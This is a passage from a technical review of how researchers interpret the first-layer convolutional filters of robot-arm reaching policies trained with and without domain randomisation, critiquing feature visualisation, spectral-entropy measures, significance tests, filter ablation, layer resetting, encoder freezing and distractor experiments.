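Scaling and jitter discourage patterns that excite the filter only when aligned with it to the exact pixel. The blur suppresses speckle, although Dai and colleagues found that some remained. Dividing the gradient by its length makes the steps the same size for weak and strong filters.

Those steps are surprisingly small. Twenty steps of length 0.1 can move the image a total distance of at most 2. A 64 by 64 pixel colour image has 12,288 values, so a change of that length spread evenly over the image alters each value by only about 0.018. Dai and colleagues either rescaled the pictures for display or took larger steps than the printed settings suggest. If they rescaled the pictures, strong contrast in a picture would not mean that the filter responds strongly.

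The averaging in step 5 also affects what the pictures show. Suppose a greyscale edge detector of 8 by 8 pixels has weights of −1 in the left four columns and +1 in the right four. With a stride of 4, it is applied at 15 horizontal positions across the image. A single vertical edge produces a full response in at most one of these positions, or a partial response in two neighbouring ones. Alternating dark and bright stripes, each four pixels wide, produce a full response in eight. The procedure therefore favours stripes, even though the filter has only one edge. Whether a filter is a plain edge detector or a Gabor-like one can be seen directly from its weights, but not from a striped picture.

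### What the filters prefer

The 2019 version reports edge detectors in the first layer, in line with the Atari Zoo. The revision reports that networks trained without randomisation had simpler and more colourful filters, while those trained with it had higher-contrast edge detectors.

This difference makes sense because a network trained in a fixed scene can learn how much red each background surface contains and treat the ball as an excess of red. Randomisation makes that unreliable, since the table may be red at one time step and green at the next. The ball's outline and its contrast with its immediate surroundings are better cues because they are present against a background of almost any colour. However, Dai and colleagues compared the filters by looking at pictures, and they give no counts of colourful filters or edge detectors.

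The Fetch networks used most of their first-layer filters, while the Jaco networks had several that looked "dead", meaning that the procedure produced no pattern for them. The exception was the Jaco network trained with randomisation and without proprioception, whose only input was the image. Dai and colleagues suggest that a Jaco network with proprioception can leave filters unused because its joint readings already give the arm's position.

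However, a filter can look dead in this procedure and still work. One example is an 8 by 8 version of the colour-opponent filter from the first section, with red weights that add up to 1, green and blue weights that add up to −0.5 each, and a bias of −0.2. Averaged over a patch of that size, random noise is close to grey, with all three channels near 0.5, so the total is about −0.2 and the ReLU outputs zero. Small changes to the image leave the output at zero, so the gradient is also zero and the procedure cannot update the image. But a patch filled with red gives 0.8, so the filter would respond to the ball. The revised paper supports this caution, since removing supposedly dead filters from the Jaco with randomisation and proprioception made it perform worse.

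For both robots, the revision describes second-layer detectors that resemble the whole red target with a blue-green surround. If Dai and colleagues kept the filter sizes of Rusu and colleagues, whose network they adapted, each second-layer filter covers 5 by 5 first-layer positions. It therefore draws on a patch of 24 by 24 pixels, which is large enough to contain a ball and some of its surroundings.

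The 2019 version gives more detail on how the robots differed in this layer. Many of the Fetch's filters were red when it trained without randomisation. With randomisation, they had more structure, often oriented patterns of red and blue. The Jaco's patterns were sparser and already had more structure without randomisation, and all its networks had filters for gradual changes of colour. With randomisation, it also developed filters that appeared to detect the red target. The Jaco's harder task thus seems to have produced some of the structure that the Fetch developed only with randomisation, but the robots also look different and use different controls, so the comparison cannot show that difficulty was the cause.

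Dai and colleagues describe the blue-green surround of the red detector as complementary to the red, and do not call the unit colour-opponent. Their caution is justified, because the surround could arise in two ways. Green and blue light around the ball may increase the unit's activation, or red light there may only decrease it. In the second case, the procedure starts with a grey surround, (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), and lowers the red towards 0 without changing green or blue, which gives a dark blue-green, (0, 0.5, 0.5).

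Both kinds of unit would help the robot distinguish a small red ball from a large red table. Establishing opponency would require giving each unit the colour test that Harris and colleagues used on image classifiers.

The preferred images for the network's outputs had larger patterns, most of which Dai and colleagues could not interpret. Red dominated the images for the Fetch trained without randomisation, while those for the Fetch trained with randomisation had a wider range of colours. In the Jaco networks trained with randomisation, only the outputs for the rotating base and the elbow, the most important joints for reaching, responded strongly to any image. However, Dai and colleagues had set the joint readings and the network's memory to zero, a combination the arm might never encounter.

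Preferred images of actions can be much clearer. *Visual Diagnostics for Deep Reinforcement Learning Policy Development* (Luo, Green and colleagues, 2018) applied the same idea to a simulated drone that collected cubes by moving left, right or forward. For a well-trained policy, the image that most favoured "left" showed something blocking the left of the camera's view. For a policy that had barely trained, noise triggered all three actions equally. This suggests that the patterns came from learning and not from optimising the image alone. However, these results concern the policy's output, and Luo and colleagues did not examine the first layer.

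### Can synthesised images be trusted?

Much of the doubt about activation maximisation comes from work on image classifiers. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) showed that a network can be altered so that its preferred images show almost anything while its behaviour on photographs stays nearly the same. They built a unit that copies a feather detector when the input is a photograph, and a doughnut detector when an added classifier identifies the input as synthesised. Activation maximisation then produces a doughnut, even though the unit detects feathers in photographs. Doing this to every unit in the last layer lowered the network's accuracy only from 69.1 to 68.7 per cent.

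In another network, instead of using the classifier, they added units with such a strongly negative bias that no photograph activated them. Synthesised images excite a network much more strongly than photographs do, so they activated the added units, which then determined the preferred images. All 512 units in one layer ended up with nearly identical preferred images, and the network's accuracy did not change.

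No one is likely to have tampered with a research robot in this way. But Geirhos and colleagues also examined ordinary networks, comparing which units in each layer respond to a photograph and to a synthesised image of the same class. The two kinds of image largely activated different units. They also proved that preferred images can be guaranteed reliable only if one already knows a great deal about the network. In their conference summary of *Don’t trust your eyes*, they recommend using the method to explore and generate hypotheses, and advise against using it to confirm them.

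This criticism hardly affects the first layer. A first-layer filter receives the image directly, so photographs and synthesised images cannot reach it by different paths, and its weights determine its response to both. The criticism does affect the second layer, which contains the apparent ball detectors. If the network has the dimensions of Rusu and colleagues' version, each second-layer filter combines 400 first-layer outputs (16 filters at 25 positions). A synthesised image can produce combinations of these outputs that never occur in the simulator. The preferred image then shows something the filter could detect, but it remains a hypothesis that these filters detect the ball until someone tests them with images of it.

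Even an untampered unit does not have a single preferred image. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) reports a test on a model of brain regions' responses. For a region that responds most strongly to faces, repeated runs produced different images, even when they started from the same random numbers. All resembled faces, but the clearest face did not produce the highest activation. The category was thus more reliable than the details, which suggests that "red with a contrasting surround" is a more reliable description of Dai and colleagues' filters than the exact shade or outline.

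Newer methods keep the image closer to real ones. Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) note in *VITAL* that standard methods produce repetitive patterns, as in the stripe example, and features irrelevant to the unit. They adjust the image so that activations throughout the network match the distribution for real reference images, rather than maximising one activation. This penalises patterns that repeat more often than they do in real images. Participants in their study found the resulting images easier to understand.

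For a policy trained with randomisation, the choice of reference images could decide the outcome. Images of the simulator's ordinary scene would bias the outcome towards a picture with an ordinary table, even if the filter works equally well on any surface.

Dai and colleagues recommend another complement, which is to find the training images that excite a filter most. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that this has a bias of its own. If one keeps every image whose activation exceeds a threshold, many of those kept exceed it only just, and a small change in the threshold can replace them and suggest a different meaning. They propose to draw images with a probability proportional to

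$$p(x)\,e^{\beta s(x)}$$

where *p* is the probability of the image in ordinary data, *s* is the activation, and β sets how strongly to favour high activations. This has no cut-off, and images that never occur in the data remain excluded however much they excite the unit.

Robot simulators offer a simpler check than photographs. A researcher can render the same scene with the ball in many places, change its colour or remove it, and record how a filter's output changes. The rendered images are real inputs for the policy and differ in only one way at a time.

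### Measuring spatial structure

Because judging pictures is subjective, Dai and colleagues also measured how organised the filters are. Their measure, power spectral entropy, starts with the Fourier transform, which describes a grid of weights as a sum of regular waves. For a grid *W* with *M* rows and *N* columns, the standard formula for the wave with *u* cycles down the grid and *v* cycles across it is:

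$$\hat W(u,v)=\sum_{m,n}e^{-2\pi i\,(um/M+vn/N)}\,W(m,n)$$

The sum runs over all rows *m* and columns *n*, both numbered from 0, and *i* is the square root of −1. (The formula printed in the paper divides both terms by the product *MN*, which is not the standard transform and is probably a slip.) The square of this number's size is the power of the wave. Dividing each power by the total gives shares *P* that add up to 1, and the entropy measures how evenly the power is spread:

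$$P(u,v)=\frac{|\hat W(u,v)|^2}{\sum_{u',v'}|\hat W(u',v')|^2},\qquad H=-\sum_{u,v}P(u,v)\,\ln P(u,v)$$

*H* is 0 if a single wave has all the power, and reaches its maximum, ln *MN*, if all waves have equal power. Dai and colleagues took this maximum as the value for random weights and reported the distance from it, which they call relative entropy, so a higher relative entropy means more structure.

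As an example, consider a 4 by 4 grid of weights in which every row is (1, 1, −1, −1), a simple edge detector. Because the rows are identical, only waves running across the grid can have any power. The sums over a single row for 0, 1, 2 and 3 cycles are 0, 2 − 2*i*, 0 and 2 + 2*i*, with squared magnitudes of 0, 8, 0 and 8. The power is split equally between two waves, so *H* is ln 2, or about 0.69.

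A filter that detects a single bright pixel could have a weight of 15 there and −1 everywhere else, so its weights also add up to zero. The wave with zero cycles in both directions has no power and the other 15 waves have equal power, so *H* is ln 15, or about 2.71. If the −1 weights were 0 instead, all 16 waves would have equal power and *H* would reach its maximum of 2.77.

| Filter of 4 by 4 weights | Entropy *H* | Relative entropy |
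|---|---|---|
| The same weight everywhere | 0 | 2.77 |
| Every row 1, 1, −1, −1 | 0.69 | 2.08 |
| Every row 0, −1, 1, 0 | 1.04 | 1.73 |
| Independent random weights, on average | 2.33 | 0.44 |
| One weight of 15, the others −1 | 2.71 | 0.06 |

Random weights do not reach the maximum entropy, because chance gives some waves more power than others. For normally distributed weights on the 8 by 8 grids in the first layer of a robot's network, the average entropy is about 3.73, and the maximum is 4.16. A trained filter with a relative entropy of 0.4 may therefore have no structure. This does not bias the comparison between networks with and without randomisation, since the same correction applies to both.

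A more serious problem is that a filter for detecting a single bright pixel scores as less organised than noise. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that their measure misses features confined to a small part of the filter. The measure also scores a filter with the same weight everywhere as the most structured, although such a filter cannot detect any edge. A rise in relative entropy could therefore mean either that the filters became better edge detectors or that they turned into uniform patches of colour.

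The measure also ignores how a filter combines colours, because it treats the red, green and blue grids separately. If all three grids are uniform, the relative entropy is the same whether the green and blue weights have the same sign as the red weights or the opposite sign. In the image classifiers of the previous section, the task seemed to affect first-layer filters mainly through these colour combinations. Relative entropy can therefore show whether randomisation changes the shapes in a filter, but not whether it changes how the filter combines colours, which probably depends most on the task.

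### How certain is the difference?

First-layer filters from networks trained with randomisation had higher relative entropy, and Dai and colleagues concluded that randomisation gives these filters more spatial structure. They found no such effect in the second layer, where the filters trained with randomisation had larger norms (the sum of the absolute values of a filter's weights).

The revised paper compares the two groups with a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test. The test statistic *D* is the largest difference, across all possible values, between the shares of filters in each group that lie below a given value. In the first layer, *D* was 0.251 for relative entropy (p = 5.71 × 10⁻²⁷) and 0.072 for the norm (p = 0.014). The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if both groups came from the same distribution and all filters were independent.

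A difference of 0.251 is moderate. With equal numbers of filters from networks with and without randomisation, the best single cut-off on relative entropy would classify 62.6 per cent of them correctly. The best cut-off on the norm would classify 53.6 per cent correctly, barely better than chance. Such a small difference in norms explains how the 2019 version could report no noticeable difference in the first layer while the revision found a p-value below the usual threshold of 0.05.

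The tiny p-value for relative entropy depends on the number of filters, which one can work out from the results. If each group has *n* filters and the largest difference is *k* filters out of *n*, the exact p-value is very nearly:

$$p\approx 2\,\frac{(n!)^2}{(n-k)!\,(n+k)!}$$

With *n* = 960, a *D* of 0.251 requires *k* = 241, and the formula gives a p-value of 5.71 × 10⁻²⁷. A *D* of 0.072 requires *k* = 69, which gives 0.014. Both p-values match the published ones. Multiplying 20 networks by 16 filters and three colour channels gives 960. The first layer therefore evidently had 16 filters, as in Rusu and colleagues' larger network, and the test evidently counted the 8 by 8 grid for each colour channel as a separate filter. Counting whole filters would give 320 per group and a p-value of around 3 × 10⁻⁹ for a *D* close to 0.251.

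These 960 grids are not independent, however. Each network contributes 48 of them, which share a random start, a history of training images and the same later layers. The three grids of one filter also receive the same error signal. If grids from the same network have an average correlation *r*, a common approximation for the number of independent observations is:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{960}{1+47r}$$

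Dai and colleagues do not report *r*, but even a modest value matters. With *r* = 0.1, the 960 grids are equivalent to about 168 independent ones. The p-value for relative entropy then rises to about 0.00005, and the p-value for the norm rises to about 0.8, so the apparent difference in norm is no longer significant. If all grids in a network were perfectly correlated, each group would have only 20 observations, and even the difference in relative entropy would have a p-value of about 0.57. The published figure of 5.71 × 10⁻²⁷ therefore greatly overstates the certainty, though the difference in structure would remain significant with a moderate correlation.

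The 2019 version is somewhat reassuring, because in it Dai and colleagues compared the filters from each random start with the pooled filters from the others. Relative entropy again captured the differences in the first layer, and the norm captured those in the second. A better test would calculate one average per network and then shuffle the labels "randomised" and "not randomised" among the ten networks for each robot and type of input. There are 252 ways to do this in each of the four groups and about four billion in all, so a consistent effect could still yield a very small p-value. Separate results for the Fetch and the Jaco would also show whether both contribute to the difference, which is so far available only as an average over the two.

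Dai and colleagues suggest that rewarding spatial structure directly during training might provide some of the benefits of randomisation without randomising anything. Even if the difference in structure is real, this would work only if structured filters help make the policy robust, and they may be just a by-product. Randomised scenes contain textures and gradual changes of colour that the ordinary simulator lacks. Because gradient descent updates the filters using patches of these scenes, the filters could pick up this structure whether or not it helps the policy.

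An experiment like the one with random labels in image classifiers could separate the two explanations. One would train a network on the same randomised images, but shuffle the rewards between attempts so that they no longer depend on reaching the ball. If its filters became just as structured, the images would explain the structure, which would then not be evidence that the filters are useful for reaching.

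## Removing and resetting filters, and how early they settle

Even if domain randomisation gives first-layer filters more spatial structure, the policy may not use it. Researchers can test this by removing filters from a trained network and measuring how much its performance drops. They can also reset a layer to its weights from earlier in training, or freeze it partway through training, to find out when its filters became good enough for the task.

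### Switching off a single filter

To ablate a filter, a researcher sets its output to zero at every position in the image and leaves the rest of the network unchanged. The later layers are not retrained to compensate for the missing output.

A large drop in performance shows that this particular policy depends on the filter, but the task may not require it, since a network that never had the filter might have learned another way to succeed. Setting the filter's output to zero can also be misleading. Suppose a filter outputs 0.5 everywhere, whatever the image shows, and a second-layer unit multiplies this by 2 and has a bias of −1, which cancels it out. Removing the filter lowers the unit's total by 1 at every position and may silence it, although the filter carried no information. Dai and colleagues recognised this problem when they disabled their networks' memory, and recommended holding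 it at its average value for that reason, but they used zero for the filters.

A small drop is just as hard to interpret, because another filter may duplicate the one removed. Suppose two filters both output 1 at the edge of the ball, and a second-layer unit adds their outputs with a bias of −0.5. Its total is 1.5 with both filters and 0.5 with either one, so it still detects the edge when one is removed. With both removed, the total is −0.5 and the ReLU outputs zero. Removing filters in groups would reveal that the policy needs one of the two, but 16 filters form 120 pairs, 560 triples and 65,535 groups of all sizes.

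A check that takes less compute is to remove all the inactive units at once, and then all the active ones. *Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes this test on the first fully connected layer of Atari agents, the layer after the convolutions. In three Pong agents with untrained filters, only 5, 7 and 11 of the 64 units were active. Silencing these units reduced the score to −21, the level of random play, while silencing all the others made almost no difference, so the inactive units were not acting as backups. However, a policy does not always use its active units. In the game Freeway, silencing them had no effect on some agents, because an agent can earn about 65 per cent of the best score by always pressing "up".

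### Ablations of the two robot arms

Dai and colleagues took the best of the five reaching policies trained in each of the eight conditions and removed one filter at a time from its first or second convolutional layer. They tested each damaged network on 80 ball positions with the Fetch, or 125 positions at a single height with the Jaco, once in the simulator's ordinary scene and once with random noise added to the camera image.

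The Fetch policies barely changed. The Jaco policies varied much more, and removing first-layer filters had a wider range of effects than removing second-layer ones. A few first-layer filters were very important, while most made little difference.

The Fetch's task leaves so much room for error that a policy could lose a filter, misjudge the ball's position by several centimetres and still succeed. Its tolerance of filter removal therefore doesn't prove that its filters are redundant. Measuring the change in the network's output would be more sensitive. Dai and colleagues mention this option but report success rates.

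The 2019 version of the study by Dai and colleagues describes one exception. In the Fetch policy trained with proprioception and without randomisation, removing a single first-layer filter raised the failure rate to 40 per cent. They thought this filter was strongly, though not exclusively, involved in locating the target. The revised version no longer mentions this exception, so it may have been peculiar to one network.

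In the Jaco policy trained with both randomisation and proprioception, one seemingly dead filter had an almost black preferred image, yet removing it cut the success rate from 81 to 72 per cent. Dai and colleagues do not name the test, but it was probably the one with noise, since policies in this group averaged 99 per cent in the ordinary scene and 90 per cent with noise. The drop amounts to about 11 of the 125 targets. If the noise affects each attempt independently, luck alone would produce a difference of this size up to one time in eleven, so the result is suggestive but not conclusive. Such a filter could be useful for detecting darkness. If most of its weights are negative and its bias is positive, it responds most strongly to dark input, so its preferred image really is black.

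Removing a filter sometimes improved a policy, but only in conditions that differed from those it was trained in. Dai and colleagues take this as a sign that the policies had overfitted, which would mean that some filters help in the training scene but hurt performance elsewhere.

They had also expected randomisation to make the filters more redundant, so losing one would matter less. In 2019 they concluded that it had, because the randomised policies outperformed the others on noisy images after losing a filter. They dropped this conclusion in the revision. Randomised policies already score higher in noise with all their filters, and losing one affects them no less. For example, a policy that falls from 90 to 80 per cent still outscores one that falls from 60 to 50, but it is no more redundant because both lose 10 points.

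Testing only the best network in each condition limits all of these comparisons. Only four pairs of networks share a robot and inputs but differ in randomisation, and the two networks in a pair may also differ by luck. Even if all four pairs had differed in the same direction, chance would produce that much agreement one time in eight. The best network can also be atypical. For example, the best Jaco policy trained with randomisation and without proprioception performed significantly better than its group's average of 65 per cent.

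### Putting a layer back to an earlier state

Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2019), in *Are All Layers Created Equal?*, proposed a test that covers a whole layer and also shows when its training mattered. The researcher saves the network's weights at intervals. After training, the researcher puts layer *l* back to its weights from an earlier time *t*, keeps all other layers at their final weights from time *T*, and measures performance without retraining:

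$$\left(\theta_1^{T},\;\ldots,\;\theta_{l-1}^{T},\;\theta_l^{t},\;\theta_{l+1}^{T},\;\ldots,\;\theta_L^{T}\right)$$

A layer's re-initialisation robustness is how well the network performs after that layer is reset to its random starting weights. Zhang and colleagues call a layer "ambient" if the network works almost as well after the reset, and "critical" if performance collapses. In a small network that read handwritten digits, only the first layer was critical. In plain convolutional classifiers, the layers near the image were also sensitive, while those near the output were robust. In residual networks, which have shortcuts that carry signals past some layers, the critical layers were spread throughout. How far a layer's weights moved during training did not predict whether it was critical.

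A network still depends on its ambient layers. When Zhang and colleagues gave any layer of the digit network *new* random weights, accuracy fell to chance, even if that layer had worked with its original random weights. The other layers had evidently adapted to those original weights. Resetting all the ambient layers of a residual network together also harmed it, just as removing two duplicate filters does more damage than removing either one.

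Dai and colleagues applied the test to both robots. Policies still worked when their later layers were reset to weights from only a few rounds into training, which lasted up to 5,000 rounds. The memory layer could be reset to its random starting weights in nearly all policies, as could the output layer in the Fetch policies. Dai and colleagues do not list the first convolutional layer among those that can safely be reset to the start, which suggests that training it mattered for both robots. However, their discussion does not give the success rates after resetting it or the point in training at which resetting it became harmless. They do report that every layer was somewhat important in the Jaco policy trained with randomisation and without proprioception. That policy had only the image as input, which would explain why it needed its trained filters.

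### Freezing the encoder partway through training

If the filters stop improving early, training them any longer wastes computation. *Improving Computational Efficiency in Visual Reinforcement Learning via Stored Embeddings* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2021) introduces SEER, a method based on this idea. Many agents store past experience as images and process these images again whenever they update their weights. SEER freezes the encoder partway through training and then stores the encoder's outputs instead of the images.

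This saves a lot of memory. In the Atari experiments, a frame takes up 7,056 bytes (84 × 84), while the encoder's output takes up 2,304 bytes (576 numbers of 4 bytes each), so the same memory holds about three times as much experience. For the simulated robots of the DeepMind Control Suite, it holds about twelve times as much.

The saving in computation is larger. Before freezing, each Atari update sends 32 stored observations forwards and backwards through the encoder. Chen and colleagues count a backward pass as two forward passes, so an update requires the equivalent of at least 96 forward passes, plus one to choose the next action. After freezing, each step needs only two forward passes, one to choose the action and one to store the new observation.

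To check that encoders settle early, Chen and colleagues first looked at spatial attention maps, which show where the encoder responds most strongly. At each position in the image, they averaged the absolute outputs of all the filters in a layer, then converted these averages into shares that add up to 1. In two Atari games and one control task, the maps changed considerably during the first 20 per cent of training and little afterwards.

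They also measured how similar each layer was to itself 10,000 steps later, using a method called SVCCA. It records the outputs of both versions of the layer for the same images, keeps the main directions in which these outputs vary, and looks for the two weighted sums, one from each version, that correlate most strongly:

$$\rho_1=\max_{a,\,b}\;\mathrm{corr}\left(a^{\top}X_t,\;b^{\top}X_{t+10{,}000}\right)$$

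Here *X* contains the layer's outputs, and *a* and *b* are the weights of the two sums. The method then finds more pairs of sums that are uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and averages all the correlations. In Walker-walk, where a two-legged figure learns to walk, the convolutional layers were very similar to themselves 10,000 steps later, while the higher layers kept changing throughout training.

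Neither attention maps nor SVCCA track individual filters. An attention map averages over filters, so it can stay the same while they change. SVCCA gives a perfect score even if two filters swap places, because it compares weighted sums of filter outputs, which don't depend on the filters' order. Putting the old layer back would then ruin the policy, because the next layer would apply the weights learned for each filter to the other's output. A first layer can therefore settle early by SVCCA and still fail the re-initialisation test at the same checkpoint.

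The short interval can also hide slow drift. If the correlation over 10,000 steps is 0.98 and the changes from one interval to the next are independent, the correlation falls to about 0.82 over 100,000 steps and 0.36 over 500,000.

The scores after freezing are a more practical test. The table compares Rainbow agents with and without SEER. The first two score columns are for equal computation (45 trillion arithmetic operations). The last two are for 500,000 steps of play with only 0.07 gigabytes of memory for stored observations. All scores are averages over five runs.

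| Game | Equal computation, Rainbow | Equal computation, with SEER | Little memory, Rainbow | Little memory, with SEER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alien | 992 | 1,173 | 1,038 | 1,135 |
| Amidar | 144 | 251 | 121 | 165 |
| Bank Heist | 146 | 277 | 162 | 152 |
| Crazy Climber | 21,580 | 28,066 | 10,498 | 17,620 |
| Krull | 2,800 | 3,278 | 2,216 | 3,069 |
| Q*bert | 2,326 | 4,124 | 2,431 | 3,231 |
| Road Runner | 10,376 | 11,794 | 10,612 | 13,064 |
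| Seaquest | 403 | 561 | 263 | 337 |

These gains from SEER do not show that the filters had settled, because SEER gives the agent more training steps for the same computation and lets it store more experience when memory is limited. Comparisons between agents with plenty of memory and the same number of training steps provide better evidence. In these comparisons, Atari agents with frozen encoders learned as well as ordinary ones, and control agents with frozen encoders fell slightly behind in only two tasks, Walker-walk and Cartpole-swingup (balancing a pole on a cart).

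In the equal-computation test, Chen and colleagues froze the Atari encoders after 50,000 steps in six games and after 100,000 in Crazy Climber and Q*bert. In the control tasks, they froze them after 10,000 to 80,000 steps. They tried several freezing times and reported the best results, so they partly chose these times in hindsight. In Amidar, freezing after 50,000, 100,000 or 150,000 steps made little difference, but each control task needed its own freezing time.

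An agent can also keep its score when researchers freeze a layer that has not settled. In the control tasks, Chen and colleagues also froze the policy's first fully connected layer, although SVCCA showed that it was still changing, and performance hardly dropped. The scores therefore show that the encoder was good enough when it was frozen, but not that it would have stayed the same with further training.

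### Settling early and being task-general

"The first fifth of training" also depends on how long training lasts. The limited-memory Atari runs lasted 500,000 steps, whereas *Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning* follows a fully trainable Breakout agent for 2 billion steps. An agent that plays for longer may reach screens it has never seen, and these could change its filters again.

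That study reports that the set of active units in the Breakout agent's first fully connected layer was already fixed after 10 million steps. Of the 61 units that were active at the start or end of the measurements, 47 were active at both. But two random sets of 54 units out of 64 would share about 46, so this overlap is hardly evidence of early settling. Overlaps between neighbouring checkpoints were above 90 per cent, which is more convincing but doesn't rule out slow drift. The study also did not track the convolutional filters.

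Outside reinforcement learning, first layers do not always settle early. *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)* (2025) reports that the first two layers of several small language models stabilised before the others, but only in the last third of training. *Continual-learning rules shape representational drift* (2026) studied an image classifier that learned a series of tasks. It scored the similarity between checkpoints, where 1 means that both represent the same pairs of images as alike or different. The earliest stage of the network scored only about 0.64 even between neighbouring checkpoints, and the score varied greatly between networks. A reinforcement-learning agent also learns from changing data, because its behaviour determines what it sees, so its first layer could drift in a similar way.

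A layer may stop changing because it has lost its ability to learn, which is called loss of plasticity. In *Revisiting Plasticity in Visual Reinforcement Learning*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2023) looked for this loss in simulated control tasks by measuring the share of active units. Randomly altering the training images greatly improved learning and kept more units active in the critic, the part of the network that predicts returns. In the encoder, the share of active units changed similarly with or without the alterations. The alterations also helped when the encoder was trained on ImageNet photographs and then frozen. Loss of plasticity in the encoder therefore probably didn't limit these agents' learning, although an average over the whole encoder is weak evidence about its first layer.

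Even a first layer that settles early and for good reasons may be specific to its task. A policy trained to reach for a red ball might develop its filters for red in the first fifth of training and perform just as well if they were frozen then, but settling early would not make those filters any more useful for reaching for a green ball.

*Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (2026) describes networks that learned geometric tasks rather than control. Their internal representations were essentially fixed after about 15 per cent of training, but their form differed between tasks. They were thread-like for distances, a two-dimensional surface for angles and separate clusters for compass directions.

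Recent systems often freeze early layers without testing whether they are general. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning Through Adaptively Pretrained Visual Encoder* (2025) freezes the first three layers of a pretrained encoder to preserve generalisation and adapts only the last layer to the new environment. *Online Adaptation of Visual Odometry Frontends with Image-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an agent that adjusts the settings of a system for estimating a camera's motion. The agent's encoder first learns a simpler, single-step version of the task and is then frozen to save memory and computation. Because these layers are frozen, neither system can show when they would have stopped changing.

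Chen and colleagues tested whether an encoder could be reused on other tasks. They trained an agent for 60,000 steps on Walker-stand, where a two-legged figure only has to stand. They then froze the encoder and continued training the rest of the network on either Walker-walk or Hopper-hop, where a one-legged figure has to hop. In both cases, the agent needed less computation than one trained from scratch, and for Walker-walk, 20,000 steps on Walker-stand were enough to help. They attributed this to the generality of convolutional features. But the higher layers also started from their Walker-stand weights, which may account for some of the advantage, and the two Walker tasks share a body.

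## Changing the scene to test what the policy detects

Removing or freezing filters can show that a policy depends on them, but not what they help it detect. To find out, researchers change one visual property of the scene, such as the colour of a nearby object, while keeping the task and the trained network the same. If the policy then fails more often, its behaviour depended on that property or on something that changed with it.

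Importance maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a network's output, cannot replace this test. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from Pong. Maps of trained agents highlight the ball and both paddles, but they don't show that the agents use the opponent's paddle, which follows the ball, to estimate the ball's height. The agents' scores drop when researchers hide the opponent or change how it moves, even though the ball is still visible.

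Dai and colleagues found similar mismatches with their robot arms. They covered parts of the image and mapped how much the network's output changed. For the Fetch trained with both randomisation and proprioception, the map showed no sign that the policy used the image of the gripper. Yet when they made the robot invisible, the policy reached only 2 per cent of the targets.

### Distractors beside the target

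Dai and colleagues placed a second object in the scene, which none of the policies had encountered in training. It was a yellow or blue ball the same size as the red target, or a red cube of the same width. The table shows the percentage of targets reached, averaged over five networks per row.

| Robot | Randomisation | Proprioception | No distractor | Yellow ball | Blue ball | Red cube |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
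| Fetch | No | No | 100.0 | 99.3 | 100.0 | 77.5 |
| Fetch | No | Yes | 100.0 | 87.5 | 99.5 | 24.3 |
| Fetch | Yes | No | 98.3 | 97.0 | 97.0 | 91.3 |
| Fetch | Yes | Yes | 99.7 | 99.5 | 99.7 | 96.3 |
| Jaco | No | No | 99.5 | 28.1 | 72.0 | 27.4 |
| Jaco | No | Yes | 99.5 | 45.1 | 91.4 | 25.8 |
| Jaco | Yes | No | 65.0 | 64.0 | 65.0 | 63.6 |
| Jaco | Yes | Yes | 99.1 | 98.7 | 99.1 | 97.0 |

A policy that relied on the one-pixel red-only filter from the first section would confuse the target with the yellow ball as easily as with the red cube, and would ignore the blue ball. A policy that relied on the one-pixel colour-opponent filter from that section would be less distracted by the yellow ball than by the red cube.

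The Jaco policy trained with neither randomisation nor proprioception fits the red-only filter well, since the yellow ball and the cube reduced its success almost equally. The Fetch policy trained with proprioception alone fits the opponent filter better, because the cube ruined its performance while the yellow ball did little damage. Neither filter explains why a blue ball reduced the Jaco policy's success by 27 percentage points. The unfamiliar object may have disturbed other filters, such as those the policy used to locate its own arm.

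The Fetch trained without randomisation or proprioception still reached 77.5 per cent of targets beside the cube, so it seems to respond to shape. Dai and colleagues suggest that it developed better vision because it also had to find its gripper in the image.

These success rates do not show where the arm went when it failed. It may have reached for the distractor or aimed between the two objects. For example, a Fetch policy that averaged the positions of everything red would come within 10 cm of the ball if the cube were less than 20 cm from the ball, and would miss if the cube were farther away. That policy could score well in this test without distinguishing the objects.

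Behaviour also can't show which layer distinguishes them. The first layer may contain no colour-opponent detectors, because the second layer can build them. An agent may also have good opponent filters in its first layer and still go to the yellow ball because later layers don't use their output.

When a policy tells two objects apart, we can infer something about its first layer. Pure red and pure yellow differ only in the green channel, so the Fetch that was much less confused by the yellow ball than by the cube must have had at least one first-layer filter with weights on green. When a policy confuses two objects, we can't infer that the first layer missed the difference, because it may have been lost in a later layer.

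### When the distractors moved

A second test by Dai and colleagues casts doubt on whether randomisation makes both robots almost immune to distractors, as it appears to in the table. They tested the best network from each group with the yellow ball and the red cube in nine different positions. The Fetch trained with randomisation and proprioception reached only 49 per cent of targets beside the cube, down from 96.3 per cent. The corresponding Jaco fell from 97 to 46 per cent.

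The average result across the nine distractor positions is far below the original result. Dai and colleagues concluded that the distractor's position hardly matters, because results varied little among the nine positions (the standard deviation was 10 points for this Fetch), but that compares the positions only with each other.

Either the original position was easier than all nine others, or the two tests differed in some other way. The choice of network cannot explain the gap, because five Fetch networks averaged 96.3 per cent in the original test and none can score above 100, so even the worst scored at least 81 per cent. Nor can the spread among the nine positions, because none of nine numbers can lie more than about 2.8 standard deviations from their mean, so even the easiest position gave less than 80 per cent.

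The new positions may have been closer to the targets, so that the distractor sometimes hid the ball from the camera or got in the arm's way. This would also explain why the yellow ball became more harmful, lowering the same Fetch's success to 86 per cent. But the cube lowered success much more than the yellow ball did, so the policy's attraction to red probably contributed too. Perhaps the cube originally stood where it barely affected the policy.

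Randomisation also helped the Fetch much less in the second test. With proprioception, the advantage from randomisation shrank from 72 percentage points to 14 when the cube was present (49 per cent with randomisation, 35 per cent without). These figures come from single networks, but they are a good reason not to conclude that randomisation taught the Fetch to recognise a ball by its shape.

### Light, noise, reflections and camera position

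Dai and colleagues also made changes that affect the whole image. They dimmed the main light, added random noise to the pixels, made the table or floor reflective, or moved the camera by 20 cm. The results table again gives the percentage of targets reached.

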